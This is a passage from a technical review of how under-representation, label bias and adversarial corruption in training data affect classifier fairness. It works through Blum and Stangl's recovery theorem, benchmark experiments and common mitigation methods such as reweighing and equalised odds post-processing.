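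When unmarried people were group B, removing all of them from the training data narrowed the gap instead of widening it. Only 7% of unmarried people in Adult have the positive label (high income), compared with 45% of married people. A model trained only on married people presumably predicts high incomes more often. Its true positive rate for unmarried people rose from 29% to 37%, and a random forest's rose from 35% to 51%.

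Some of the flat rows are weaker evidence of no effect than they appear to be. German Credit has 1,000 records, so a tenth of it contains about 19 people aged 25 or under, about 11 of them positive. The gap's standard deviation across runs was around 0.1, and ten runs could easily miss a real change of that size. On Adult, the standard deviation was 0.02 for women, so the lack of any effect at 80% deletion is much more convincing.

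Label bias had a far larger effect than under-representation. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels in Adult widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. The true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 40%, then to 7% with 80% flipped and 5% with all flipped, while the rate for men stayed at 60% or 61%. The formula predicts a rate of zero for women once ν passes one half, and the measured rates came close to that even though the model had no direct access to gender.

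In the chest X-rays, the network detected 44% of sick women, but only 3% when all their positive labels were flipped. A drop that large would be hard to miss in results reported separately for women, but the overall figures change less. On Adult, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 when every positive woman was mislabelled.

### Why features that reveal the group matter

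The formula assumes that the learner can identify members of group B, but Ceccon and colleagues withheld group membership from their models. The models could still infer it to varying degrees from proxies. To measure how well, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict group membership from the remaining features and calculated its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

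| Dataset and group B | Proxy strength | Group A's true positive rate, before and after flipping all | Group B's true positive rate, before and after flipping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 46% → 52% | 44% → 3% |
| Adult, unmarried | 0.99 | 65% → 65% | 29% → 2% |
| Crime, non-white | 0.98 | 90% → 85% | 57% → 18% |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 61% → 60% | 53% → 5% |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.89 | 70% → 70% | 61% → 42% |
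| German Credit, 25 or under | 0.79 | 89% → 79% | 82% → 54% |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.69 | 85% → 22% | 68% → 7% |
| Folktables, non-white | 0.68 | 83% → 75% | 79% → 66% |

Where proxies are strong, the harm falls almost entirely on group B. Where they are weak, both groups suffer. A short calculation explains why. Suppose the features say nothing about group membership, a share w of the people with any given file belong to group B, and the two groups have the same true chances. Flipping a share ν of group B's positives then lowers the recorded chance for everyone with that file to η(x)(1 − wν), and the classifier applies one cut-off to both groups:

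η(x) ≥ 1 / (2(1 − wν))

In Folktables, group B is 11% of the data. If all its positive labels were flipped to negative, the shared cut-off would be 0.56, which excludes relatively few people. If group B made up 40% of the data, the cut-off would be 0.83. The bias therefore had little effect on Folktables both because the proxies are weak and because group B is small. Ceccon and colleagues discuss only the weak proxies.

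COMPAS has weak proxies and a much larger group B, and models trained on it did badly for both groups. With all of the Black defendants' favourable labels flipped, logistic regression correctly identified only 22% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, and 7% of the Black ones. The equal opportunity gap was 0.15, slightly smaller than with no injected bias. The support vector machine predicted that every defendant would reoffend, which reduced the gap to zero. Anyone who reported only the gap would conclude that label bias had done no harm on COMPAS, or had even helped.

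Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies by removing the feature most closely related to the group, retraining at each level of flipping, and repeating this until the second classifier did little better than chance. They report in the short version of the study that proxy strength on Adult fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.57 with 6, and that the weaker the proxies were, the more slowly the gap grew as label bias increased. On Folktables, proxy strength started at only 0.68, and removing features made less difference.

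This is good evidence that label bias can make a classifier single out group B only if the features carry some information about group membership. It is less clear that removing features is worthwhile. Each dropped feature may also have carried information about income or employment, and a gap can shrink because the model has become worse for the advantaged group, as happened with COMPAS.

### Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training

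If only group B's labels are wrong, it might be better to leave group B out of the training data. Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20% of group B's positive labels and compared training with and without the group. Leaving it out lowered the equal opportunity gap from 0.43 to 0.29 for unmarried people in Adult, from 0.39 to 0.28 for Crime, and from 0.16 to 0.11 for the skin photographs. For women in Adult, the gap was 0.21 either way.

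They report that leaving the group out gave the smaller gap in six of the eight pairings, with COMPAS and the chest X-rays as exceptions. But in their main results, leaving it out gave the smaller gap for those two as well (0.16 against 0.21 for COMPAS, and 0.06 against 0.09 for the X-rays). The differences are small, and the benefit is far larger than the variation between runs only for the unmarried people in Adult.

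Leaving group B out works only if group A's rule suits group B, and Blum and Stangl's model does not assume that it does. The two groups' rules differ in the artificial data from Akpinar and colleagues' sandbox. If the three features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, group A's rule contradicts group B's for about 60% of group B, which is worse than random guessing. On the usual benchmarks, a rule learned from one group evidently transfers fairly well to the other. Checking this for a new dataset requires some reliable labels from group B.

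### When selection bias does damage

Ceccon and colleagues deleted people's records only at random. Legast and colleagues compared random deletion with self-selection, which removes mostly low scorers from group B, and malicious selection, which removes positives from group B and negatives from group A. They ran this comparison on their student datasets and included each student's sex as a model input. The results below are for random forests trained without mitigation and scored on the original test sets.

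They also varied the difficulty of the task. The full data on the two online courses has 17 features, including how often a student logged in and used the course forum. For a harder version, they kept only the nine features from the registration file, such as region, age band and previous education. The data on Portuguese pupils, in its original and balanced versions, served as the small dataset.

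| | Large data, strong features | Large data, weak features | Small data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | negligible | negligible | limited, and smaller when base rates are equal |
| Self-selection | negligible | less fair, less accurate | less fair |
| Malicious selection | very limited until extreme levels | much less fair | very limited up to a threshold, which is higher when base rates are equal |

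Random deletion behaved as the formula predicts, even with weak features. It did somewhat more harm in the original pupil data, where base rates differ, than in the balanced version, where only the loss of records mattered. Boys pass less often than girls, so deleting them raises the overall base rate, from about 85% to 87% when every boy is gone. That should make the model predict a pass slightly too often, and the false positive rate did stay closer to its starting value in the balanced data. Legast and colleagues attribute the extra harm to a lower overall base rate, but the rate rises.

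Self-selection should make a classifier too lenient towards group B, because most of the missing people are weak candidates. In the earlier example, where 100 positives and 400 negatives opted out, c is about 0.81 and the cut-off falls to about 0.45. These figures are approximate because self-selection depends on scores as well as labels. With weak features, the resulting unfairness grew most when group B was a small minority. When group B was 82% of the students, the loss of accuracy was easier to see because the errors affected more people.

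Malicious selection moves both cut-offs, in opposite directions. If it removes a share p_u of group B's positives and of group A's negatives, the formula gives

cut-off for group B = 1 / (2 − p_u)

cut-off for group A = (1 − p_u) / (2 − p_u)

At p_u = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.33 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so a student with an even chance of passing gets a favourable prediction in group A and an unfavourable one in group B. At p_u = 0.9, the cut-offs are 0.09 and 0.91. At p_u = 1, every student left in group A has passed and every student left in group B has failed, so the model can predict the outcome from sex alone.

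Cut-offs this far apart did little harm to the models with strong features because moving a cut-off changes predictions only for people whose chances lie near it. If the records of a student's logins and coursework put the chance of passing at 95% or 5%, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.67 changes nothing. When the model has only region and education, many students have middling chances, and the same shift reclassifies a lot of them. The table of limits for δ follows the same pattern. Legast and colleagues found that selection bias could make more trees in the forest use a student's sex without any visible effect on accuracy or fairness, as long as the other features were informative.

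Label bias was harmful in every dataset tested. In the social science course, it hardly affected the overall measures, because men are less than 12% of the students, but it did affect the measures that compare the groups.

Leaving group B out of the training data after self-selection gave models about as good as those trained on the original data, or better, in the two large courses with weak features. It did not work for the small pupil datasets. After malicious selection, leaving group B out brought the gaps between groups close to zero in every dataset, but accuracy often fell because group A's data was biased too. A model trained on group A with many of its failures missing predicts too many passes for both groups, so its predictions can be inaccurate even when the gap between groups is small.

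### Is under-representation overemphasised?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature has "overemphasized" under-representation in training data, though they phrase this as a question in the title of the short version. For random under-representation, their experiments match the formula. When group B is smaller but keeps accurate labels and the same mix of people, the classifier learns much the same rule until the group has almost disappeared.

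The claim does not extend to deletion that depends on the label. In the formula, deleting positives and flipping them both raise the cut-off, and one can compare them directly. Flipping a share ν gives a cut-off of 1/(2 − 2ν), and keeping a share β_pos gives 1/(1 + β_pos). The two are equal when

β_pos = 1 − 2ν

Flipping 20% of group B's positives is therefore as bad as deleting 40% of them, and flipping 40% is as bad as deleting 80%. Deleting a good candidate removes one positive from the records. Flipping the label also adds a false negative, so it shifts the balance by two and does twice the harm per person. The gap in the benchmark experiments is much larger than this factor of two because they compare label bias with the one form of deletion that does not move the cut-off.

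Legast and colleagues make a similar objection, asking researchers to state which kind of selection bias they mean and to be careful about generalising from one kind to another. Their own results still partly support the claim. With plenty of data and informative features, even malicious selection had little effect until it became extreme, so under-representation may well be a minor problem for a lender with detailed files on hundreds of thousands of people. It is harder to dismiss for an employer who has a few hundred CVs and whose strongest applicants from group B went elsewhere.

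With group B removed entirely, balanced accuracy for women in the chest X-rays and for people with dark skin in the photographs fell about three to four points further behind the other group's. Both changes were modest but statistically significant. The condition itself can look different in images of the two groups, and when it does, group A's data cannot make up for the missing examples.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". Accurately labelled data from disadvantaged groups is usually scarce, so they advise setting it aside for testing a model before using any for training. Legast and colleagues agree that this can help even when selection bias affects both groups, provided the remaining training data is good enough. The advice is also sensible because a reliable test set for group B is the only way to learn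 whether group A's rule works for group B.

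## When a fairness constraint recovers the original classifier

Ordinary training on badly biased records can produce a classifier that rejects everyone in group B. Such a classifier has a true positive rate of zero in group B, so an equal opportunity constraint forces it to reject everyone in group A too. Because group A's records are accurate, this increases the classifier's error. Blum and Stangl worked out when the increase is large enough for constrained training to recover h\*.

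### The two conditions

Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a population in which h\* accepts the same share p of both groups and true labels differ from h\* at the same rate δ. The learner considers only classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data and picks the one with the fewest errors there. That classifier is h\* if both of these inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − δβ_neg) > 0

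(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)β_neg − δβ_pos(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The first rules out the classifier that rejects everyone in both groups, and the second rules out the one that accepts everyone.

The first inequality concerns the people whom h\* accepts. In group A, a share 1 − δ of them are positive and δ are negative, so rejecting them all adds a net 1 − 2δ errors per person. In group B, for each such person in the original population, the biased records contain (1 − δ)β_pos(1 − ν) positives and (1 − δ)β_posν + δβ_neg negatives. Subtracting the negatives from the positives gives the expression that r multiplies. If it is negative, rejecting these people appears to reduce errors in group B, but h\* still has lower error than this alternative if the added errors in group A outweigh that apparent reduction. The second inequality makes the same comparison for the people whom h\* rejects.

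The previous section's example, with δ and β_pos both 1/3, shows the constraint's effect. Group B had 1,800 members before deletion, and the classifier from ordinary training rejected them all. We now add 5,400 members of group A, so that r is 0.25, and count errors on the biased data.

| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h\* in both groups | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 | yes |
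| h\* in A, reject all of B | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 | no |
| Reject everyone | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 | yes |
| Accept everyone | 2,700 | 900 | 3,600 | yes |

Without a constraint, the learner picks the second rule, which makes 100 fewer errors than h\*. The fairness constraint excludes that rule, and h\* makes the fewest errors of the rules that remain.

Group A can do this only if it is large enough and its labels are informative enough. The next table gives the limit that δ must stay below for the theorem to hold however severe the bias is. Blum and Stangl state several of these limits, and the others follow from the same inequalities.

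| Group B's share, r | Limit on δ, any deletion | Limit on δ, any deletion and flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the last column allows any ν below 1. Ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group B once ν passes one half, but with r = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the constraint still recovers h\* when 90% of the group's positive examples are mislabeled as negative. The remaining 10% are a representative sample of the group's good candidates, so with unlimited data they are enough to measure its true positive rate.

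### One cut-off for both groups

The two inequalities amount to a single statement about cut-offs. If both groups have the same spread of true chances, a classifier with equal true positive rates uses the same cut-off in each. The constraint therefore stops the learner from setting a harsh standard for group B alone. It has to choose one standard for everybody, and the one with the fewest recorded errors is

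T = (1 − r + rβ_neg) / (2(1 − r) + r(β_neg + β_pos(1 − 2ν)))

If heavy flipping in a very large group B makes the denominator zero or negative, training rejects everyone. In Blum and Stangl's model, any cut-off between δ and 1 − δ gives the same decisions as h\*. The condition T < 1 − δ gives the first inequality, and T > δ gives the second.

Here are three cases, all with β_neg = 1. The middle one is the illustration above.

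| r | δ | β_pos | ν | First inequality | Second inequality | B's cut-off, no constraint | Shared cut-off T | T must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

For the first case, the left side of the first inequality is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1) = 0.6425, so the case passes easily. However, ordinary training also recovers h\* without the constraint, because group B's uncorrected cut-off of 0.77 is already below 0.9. In the middle case, the constraint is needed to recover h\*.

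For the last case, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.4) = −0.0208. The case fails narrowly, and would pass if group B made up less than about 36% of the population, but the consequences are still bad. If h\* accepts half of each group, ordinary training keeps h\* for group A and rejects all of group B, which gives an error rate of 44% on the original data. With the constraint, training equalises the groups by denying loans to everyone, and the error rate rises to 50%.

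Real people's chances of being positive leave no gap between δ and 1 − δ, so exact recovery should not be expected outside the model, but the constrained classifier can still come close to the best one. Suppose the chances in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with r = 0.25 and β_pos = 1/3. Ordinary training uses a cut-off of 0.75 for group B and finds 44% of its positives. With the constraint, both groups get a cut-off of 0.55 and a true positive rate of 70%, compared with 75% under the best classifier. The error rate is 25.2%, against a minimum of 25%. Group A's true positive rate drops by five points, which seems acceptable given group B's gain of 26 points.

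### Why the proof works

Blum and Stangl first show that h\* satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Deleting or relabelling positives at random leaves its true positive rate unchanged, so group B's rate still matches group A's. This step fails if raters are harder on some candidates than on others.

A rival classifier gains nothing by departing from h\* in both directions at once. With δ = 0.1, suppose a rival rejects 10 people whom h\* accepts and accepts 90 people whom h\* rejects. Each group includes 9 people who are truly positive. Following h\* for all 100 people keeps the number of accepted positives at 9 but cuts the number of accepted negatives from 81 to 1, so the true positive rate stays the same and the errors fall.

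The exchange still works under the bias. Deletion and flipping affect both sets of 9 positives equally, so their effects cancel, and deleting negatives reduces the saving but does not eliminate it. Blum and Stangl repeat the exchange within each group until the rival classifier differs from h\* in only one direction.

Equal opportunity then forces the departures from h\* to match in the two groups. If the rival classifier rejects a share Δ of group A whom h\* would accept, it must reject the same share of group B. The total recorded error changes linearly with Δ, so it is lowest at an endpoint. The endpoints are the classifier that rejects everyone, the one that accepts everyone, and h\*. Comparing the errors of these three classifiers gives the two inequalities.

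Blum and Stangl note that the argument also shows the conditions are tight. If the first inequality is strictly reversed, rejecting everyone produces fewer recorded errors than h\*, and if the second is strictly reversed, accepting everyone does.

### Equalised odds, demographic parity and reweighting

The inequalities rule out any other classifier that meets the constraint with fewer errors on the recorded labels. But h\* can itself violate equalised odds or demographic parity on the biased data, and then training under that constraint cannot recover it even if the inequalities hold. The table compares these constraints with reweighting, which gives group B's recorded positives extra weight and then trains without a constraint.

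| Method | Deletion only | Flipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | recovers h\* | recovers h\* | recovers h\* |
| Equalised odds | recovers h\* | fails | fails |
| Demographic parity | fails unless deletion is random | recovers h\* | fails unless deletion is random |
| Reweighting | recovers h\* | recovers h\* | can fail |

For the three constraints, "recovers" means under the two inequalities.

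Equalised odds fails under label bias because it also compares false positive rates. As with the flipped test set described earlier, even an h\* that makes no mistakes appears to have false positives in group B but none in group A. Lowering group B's false positive rate requires rejecting some of the people h\* accepts, which also lowers the true positive rate, so no classifier for group B can match h\* in group A on both rates. Deletion doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't change the false positive rate.

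Demographic parity fails to recover h\* under deletion even in a simple case. Blum and Stangl set δ = 0, p = 1/2 and β_pos = 1/2. Out of 100 members of group B, 25 positives and 50 negatives remain. On these records, h\* accepts a third of group B and half of group A, which violates parity. If group B is no larger than group A, the most accurate way to comply on these records is to accept a quarter of group B's negatives as well. In the original population, this classifier over-corrects, accepting 62.5% of group B and 50% of group A.

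Blum and Stangl are too pessimistic when they write that parity has similar limitations under label bias. Flipping labels doesn't change the share of each group that h\* approves, so h\* still satisfies parity. The three-way comparison then gives the same inequalities as for equal opportunity. This result agrees with the label bias experiments by Wick and colleagues.

Reweighting works for either kind of bias alone. After deletion of positives, each remaining positive gets a weight of 1/β_pos. After flipping, with b as group A's base rate, the weight is

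Z = (1 − b(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − b))

In both cases the weights bring group B's base rate up to group A's. For example, with b = 0.4 and ν = 0.25, a group of 1,000 has 300 recorded positives and 700 recorded negatives. A weight of 1.56 makes the positives count as 467, which is 40% of the new total.

When both kinds of bias are present, their effects on the base rate can cancel out. In Blum and Stangl's example, δ = 0, p = 1/4, ν = 1/2, β_pos = 1 and β_neg = 1/3. If group B starts with 300 positives and 900 negatives, deletion leaves 300 of each, and flipping turns 150 of the positives negative. The data then contain 150 positives among 600 people, or 25%, which is the true base rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people whom h\* accepts now have 150 positive labels and 150 negative ones, so on group B, h\* has the same training error as rejecting everyone.

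Slightly more bias, with ν = 0.6 and β_neg = 0.2, breaks the tie. The base rate is still 25%, but the people whom h\* accepts have 120 positive labels and 180 negative ones, so reweighted training rejects them all. Equal opportunity still recovers h\* as long as group A is large enough, and the learner doesn't need to know which bias occurred. By contrast, Blum and Stangl warn that the form of a reweighting correction depends on the exact bias model.

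### Extensions to other data and classifiers

Sharma and Deshpande replaced the exchange argument with an argument about cut-offs. The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity applies one cut-off on η(x) to each group, and the constraint moves the two cut-offs in opposite directions. Training recovers h\* if and only if both cut-offs can lie between δ and 1 − δ at the same time. They present the conditions as necessary and sufficient, and call this slightly stronger than the original theorem. Blum and Stangl had already described what happens when either inequality fails, so the new proof method is a more important contribution than the restated theorem.

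One extension lets the rate at which labels differ from h\* vary from person to person. The same two inequalities are sufficient as long as that rate never exceeds δ. Sharma assumes that h\* accepts equal shares of both groups and that base rates are equal, and infers that h\* satisfies equal opportunity. This does not follow, so equal opportunity must be assumed separately. Suppose h\* accepts half of each group, and labels differ from it for 20% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Both base rates are 50%, but the true positive rates are 80% and 90%, so the constraint rules out h\* even on clean data.

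Another extension covers any distribution of people by letting the target classifier abstain. For example, a lender might send doubtful applications to a human, with a loss of δ for each one and a loss of 1 for a wrong decision. The best policy is to accept people whose probability of being positive is at least 1 − δ, reject those whose probability is at most δ, and abstain in between. This creates the gap between the probabilities of accepted and rejected people that real data lacks. If the policy satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the two inequalities hold, then the constrained classifier trained on biased data makes the same decisions as the policy for all of those people.

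The value of that guarantee depends on how many people fall in the middle range, where the classifier abstains. If people's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the classifier abstains on 20% of them when the penalty for abstaining is 0.4, and on 80% when it is 0.1.

The extension to arbitrary sets of permitted classifiers is weaker. The most accurate rule in a restricted set, such as all straight-line boundaries, need not be a cut-off on η(x) at all. Sharma therefore requires the best rule to be robust, meaning that it stays the best when η(x) changes slightly, by an amount that a number ε limits. The bias must satisfy

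(1 − ε)β_neg ≤ β_pos ≤ (1 + ε)β_neg

r((1 − ν)β_pos − (1 − ε)β_neg) + ε(1 − r) ≥ 0

r((1 + ε)β_neg − (1 − ν)β_pos) + ε(1 − r) ≥ 0

With ε = 0.05, most of group B can be missing, but the retention rates for good and bad candidates have to be within 5% of each other. If nobody is missing, the conditions reduce to ν ≤ ε/r, so up to 25% of the labels can be wrong when group B is a fifth of the population.

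Sharma also gives conditions for demographic parity and describes them as exact:

β_pos(1 − δ)(1 − 2δ − 2r(ν − δ)) + δβ_neg(1 − 2δ − 2r(1 − δ)) > 0

β_posδ(1 − 2r(1 − ν) − 2δ(1 − r)) + (1 − δ)β_neg(1 − 2δ(1 − r)) > 0

For flipping alone, these conditions simplify to those for equal opportunity, as they should. For deletion they appear to be wrong, because Blum and Stangl's example with p and β_pos both equal to one half satisfies them even though h\* violates parity on the biased data. The proof treats the share of group B predicted positive as if deletion left it unchanged.

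Bias can also build up over several rounds, for instance when a firm trains each year's model on the applicants whom last year's practices left in the files. Sharma derives a limit on the number of rounds t after which recovery is still possible:

t < log K / log(1/β_neg), where K = (1 − 2δ)(1 − r)/((1 − δ)r) − δ/(1 − δ) + 2

With r = 0.25, δ = 0.1 and β_neg = 0.5, K is 4.56 and the limit is two rounds. This limit cannot hold for every kind of bias, because three rounds of random deletion that each halve group B are equivalent to one round with β_pos = β_neg = 1/8, and h\* is then recoverable by the single-round theorem. The limit may still be a useful warning about bias that does compound.

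### How much data recovery takes

These results all assume unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested recovery on finite samples from their sandbox's artificial population. They set r = 0.2 and δ = 0.4 and deleted only positive members of group B. Their paper omits the term −rδ from the recovery condition, but their settings satisfy the full condition at every level of deletion.

Their logistic regression had three coefficients for each group and a shared intercept, seven parameters in all. They trained it with and without an equalised odds constraint, which should work as well as equal opportunity when deletion is the only bias. They measured how often each model agreed with h\* on test data without injected bias, averaging over 50 repetitions.

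| Training examples | Average agreement with h\*, constrained model | Compared with the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84% | often worse under little to moderate bias |
| 3,000 | 94% | worse when 20% or less of B's positives are missing |
| 30,000 | 98% | better at almost every level of bias |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with h\* on only about 64% of group B. Group B made up a fifth of the examples, or 60 people, and about half of them were positive. Agreement was low because the deletion left about three positives from which to estimate the group's true positive rate.

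Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many practical applications have too little data, or too little bias, for the constraint to be worth using. The theory explains why it doesn't help when there is too little bias. At δ = 0.4, ordinary training with unlimited data still produces h\* until a third of group B's positives are missing. Below that level, the bias causes no error for the constraint to correct, and in a small sample the constraint adds error by matching two badly estimated rates.

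Their example is also hard because the labels disagree with h\* so often that learning from them takes a lot of data. A lender with more predictive features would presumably need fewer examples, but ordinary training would then also work after more deletion. They did not test equal opportunity with one-sided label flipping, where it should outperform equalised odds.

They then dropped the theorem's assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training examples. When the base rate was 80% in group A and 50% in group B, and 40% of group B's positives were missing, the constrained model agreed with h\* on 42% of group B, which is worse than random guessing. Agreement in group B fell to 69% when 99% of the group was removed at random, but stayed above 90% with milder deletion. When the first feature was missing for everyone in group B, average agreement was 64%. Adjusting a trained model's outputs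 to satisfy equalised odds gave results similar to the constraint's when the theorem's assumptions held, but not always when they failed.

### When only the mix of groups changes

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study a simpler kind of bias and a different constraint, which requires equal error rates across groups. The training data contains the groups in the wrong proportions, but each classifier has the same error rate within each group as it would in the real population. They ask whether enforcing the constraint during training lowers the overall error in the real population.

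Let e_A and e_B be the error rates of an unconstrained classifier, with e_B the higher, and let e be the common error rate under the constraint. The constraint lowers the overall error if group A's share of the real population is below

(e_B − e) / (e_B − e_A)

Suppose the unconstrained classifier misclassifies 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and the constrained one misclassifies 18% of each. The constraint then lowers the overall error only if group A makes up less than 60% of the real population. If the groups are equally common, the error falls from 20% to 18%, but if group A makes up 70%, it rises from 16% to 18%. Under-representation in the training data is therefore not enough to justify the constraint on grounds of accuracy, because group B must also be common enough in the real population for its gains to outweigh group A's losses.

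Maity and colleagues extend the analysis to error rates that depend on both group and label, which covers deleting group B's positives. They construct a case in which the constraint does harm even though the best classifier for the real population satisfies it. The same thing happens in the last of the three numerical cases above, where h\* satisfies equal opportunity but loses to a classifier that rejects everyone. Maity and colleagues also divide the difference between the training data and the real population into a part the constraint can correct and a part it cannot, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for when enforcing fairness helps.

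### Corruption by an adversary

Recovery in Blum and Stangl's model depends on the bias not varying with people's features. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study the opposite extreme, where an adversary who knows the learning method and the true population can replace a randomly chosen share α of the training records with anything, including invented features, groups and labels.

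They proved that no learning method is safe against this in general, however much data it has. For any method there is a population and an adversary for which, at least half the time, the demographic parity gap exceeds that of the best available classifier by at least

α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α))

up to a maximum of 1, where P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. With 1% of the records corrupted, the excess gap is at least 2 points if the groups are equally large, 11 points if the smaller one is 5% of the population, and 51 points if it is 1%. The result for equal opportunity is similar but depends on how common positive members of the smaller group are.

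The proof constructs two populations that differ only in a few rare records and need different classifiers. The adversary adds counterfeit records that make the two corrupted datasets look identical, so the learner cannot tell which population its data came from. In another version, the learner returns a classifier that is as accurate as any available but needlessly unfair. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this more worrying because nobody monitoring accuracy would notice.

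These results are worst cases. In the proof of the parity result, the learner has only two classifiers to choose from. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) let the learner take any classifier and, for a randomly chosen fraction of people, replace its prediction with a weighted coin flip. The table shows how much accuracy the adversary can then make the learner lose, compared with the best fair classifier on the true population.

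| Constraint | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | proportional to α |
| Calibration | at most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | proportional to √α |
| Equalised odds | a constant, however small α is |
| Predictive parity | a constant, however small α is |

Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved people be truly positive in both groups. The result for calibration applies to classifiers that output probabilities, and the learner can choose, after the data is corrupted, how to group those probabilities. A loss proportional to α is the best that any learner can guarantee even without a fairness constraint.

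Randomly changing some decisions is enough to restore demographic parity. In a group that makes up a share r of the population, the adversary can shift the approval rate by about α/r. Correcting this shift requires changing decisions for about α/r of the group, which is only about α of the whole population.

Equal opportunity is harder to repair. Suppose the best classifier finds 95% of the positives in a small group, and the adversary adds a few records that raise the measured rate to 100%. To lower that rate, the learner would have to find the counterfeit records, which Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. Otherwise, it would have to raise the other group's rate to 100%, which may mean approving many people who should be refused. At α = 1%, √α is 10%, so the difference between the two constraints can be large.

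An adversary who can outweigh a very small group's real records can set both of the group's error rates to almost any values. Equalised odds then requires the classifier to have those same rates on everyone else.

Demographic parity therefore does better than equal opportunity against an adversary, but worse against label-dependent deletion. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the size of the loss and the second concerns whether the constraint recovers h\*. In the example where parity fails, with half of group B's positives missing and r = 0.25, deletion removes 6.25% of the population's records. The classifier that satisfies parity wrongly approves 12.5% of group B, or 3.1% of the population. It misses h\*, but its loss is about half the share of records removed. Equal opportunity loses nothing here because the deletion was random among group B's positives.

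## Comparing mitigation methods under injected bias

Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem assumes unlimited data and a learner that finds the best classifier satisfying equal opportunity. Developers usually pick a ready-made method from a software toolkit, and many of these methods use a different fairness criterion or change the data without imposing any constraint. Researchers have compared the common methods by injecting bias into training data and testing on the original data. Some of their results conflict, largely because they injected different biases into different kinds of data.

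### How the methods work

In Sharma's (2026) simulations with injected bias, methods that change the data, the training or the outputs were not equivalent, although in theory the choice between them hardly matters. As *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* explains, the most accurate fair classifier applies a separate cut-off to each group, and a method can produce those cut-offs at any of the three stages.

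Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced, changes how much each training record counts. For a record in group s with recorded label y, the weight is

weight = (records in group s × records with label y) / (all records × records in group s with label y)

A combination of group and label that is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated gets a weight above 1. The earlier worked example, with β_pos = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, left 9,500 training records:

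| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 3,000 | 0.89 | 2,684 |
| Group A, negative | 4,500 | 1.07 | 4,816 |
| Group B, positive | 400 | 1.79 | 716 |
| Group B, negative | 1,600 | 0.80 | 1,284 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35.8%. Training on these records without the weights would apply a cut-off of 0.5 to group A and 0.77 to group B. With the weights, the cut-offs are 0.54 and 0.56.

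Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum's adaptive reweighting, from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), repeatedly trains a classifier, measures how far it violates a chosen fairness criterion, and adjusts the weights of the training examples to reduce the violation. Like reweighing, the method changes no labels or features and works with any standard learning algorithm.

Massaging changes labels until the two groups' recorded base rates match. A ranking model scores everyone, and the program relabels group B's highest-scoring negatives as positive and the same number of group A's lowest-scoring positives as negative. In the worked example, this takes 316 changes in each group. All 316 changes in group A replace correct labels with wrong ones, as do at least 216 in group B, because only 100 of its negatives were mislabelled.

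Exponentiated gradient penalizes violations of the fairness constraint during training. It trains a classifier, raises the penalty for any violation that remains, and repeats. The result is a random mixture of these classifiers, so the same applicant could get different answers at different times. Grid search, a deterministic version, tries a set of penalties and keeps one classifier.

Prejudice remover adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with the amount of information that the predictions carry about group membership.

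Equalised odds post-processing randomly reverses some of a finished model's predictions. It chooses the probability of reversal for each group and prediction by solving a small optimisation problem, so that false positive and false negative rates match across groups with the least loss of accuracy. The method has to estimate those error rates from the recorded labels. A calibrated variant instead gives some randomly chosen people their group's average score.

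Reject option classification changes only the predictions the model is least sure of. Within a band of predicted probabilities around one half, it accepts everyone in group B and rejects everyone in group A. The program sets the width of the band to reduce the measured gap between the groups in either approval rates, true positive rates or both error rates averaged together.

The simplest method, known as blinding or fairness through unawareness, removes the group attribute from the data. The model can then treat the groups differently only through proxies.

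### The first broad audit

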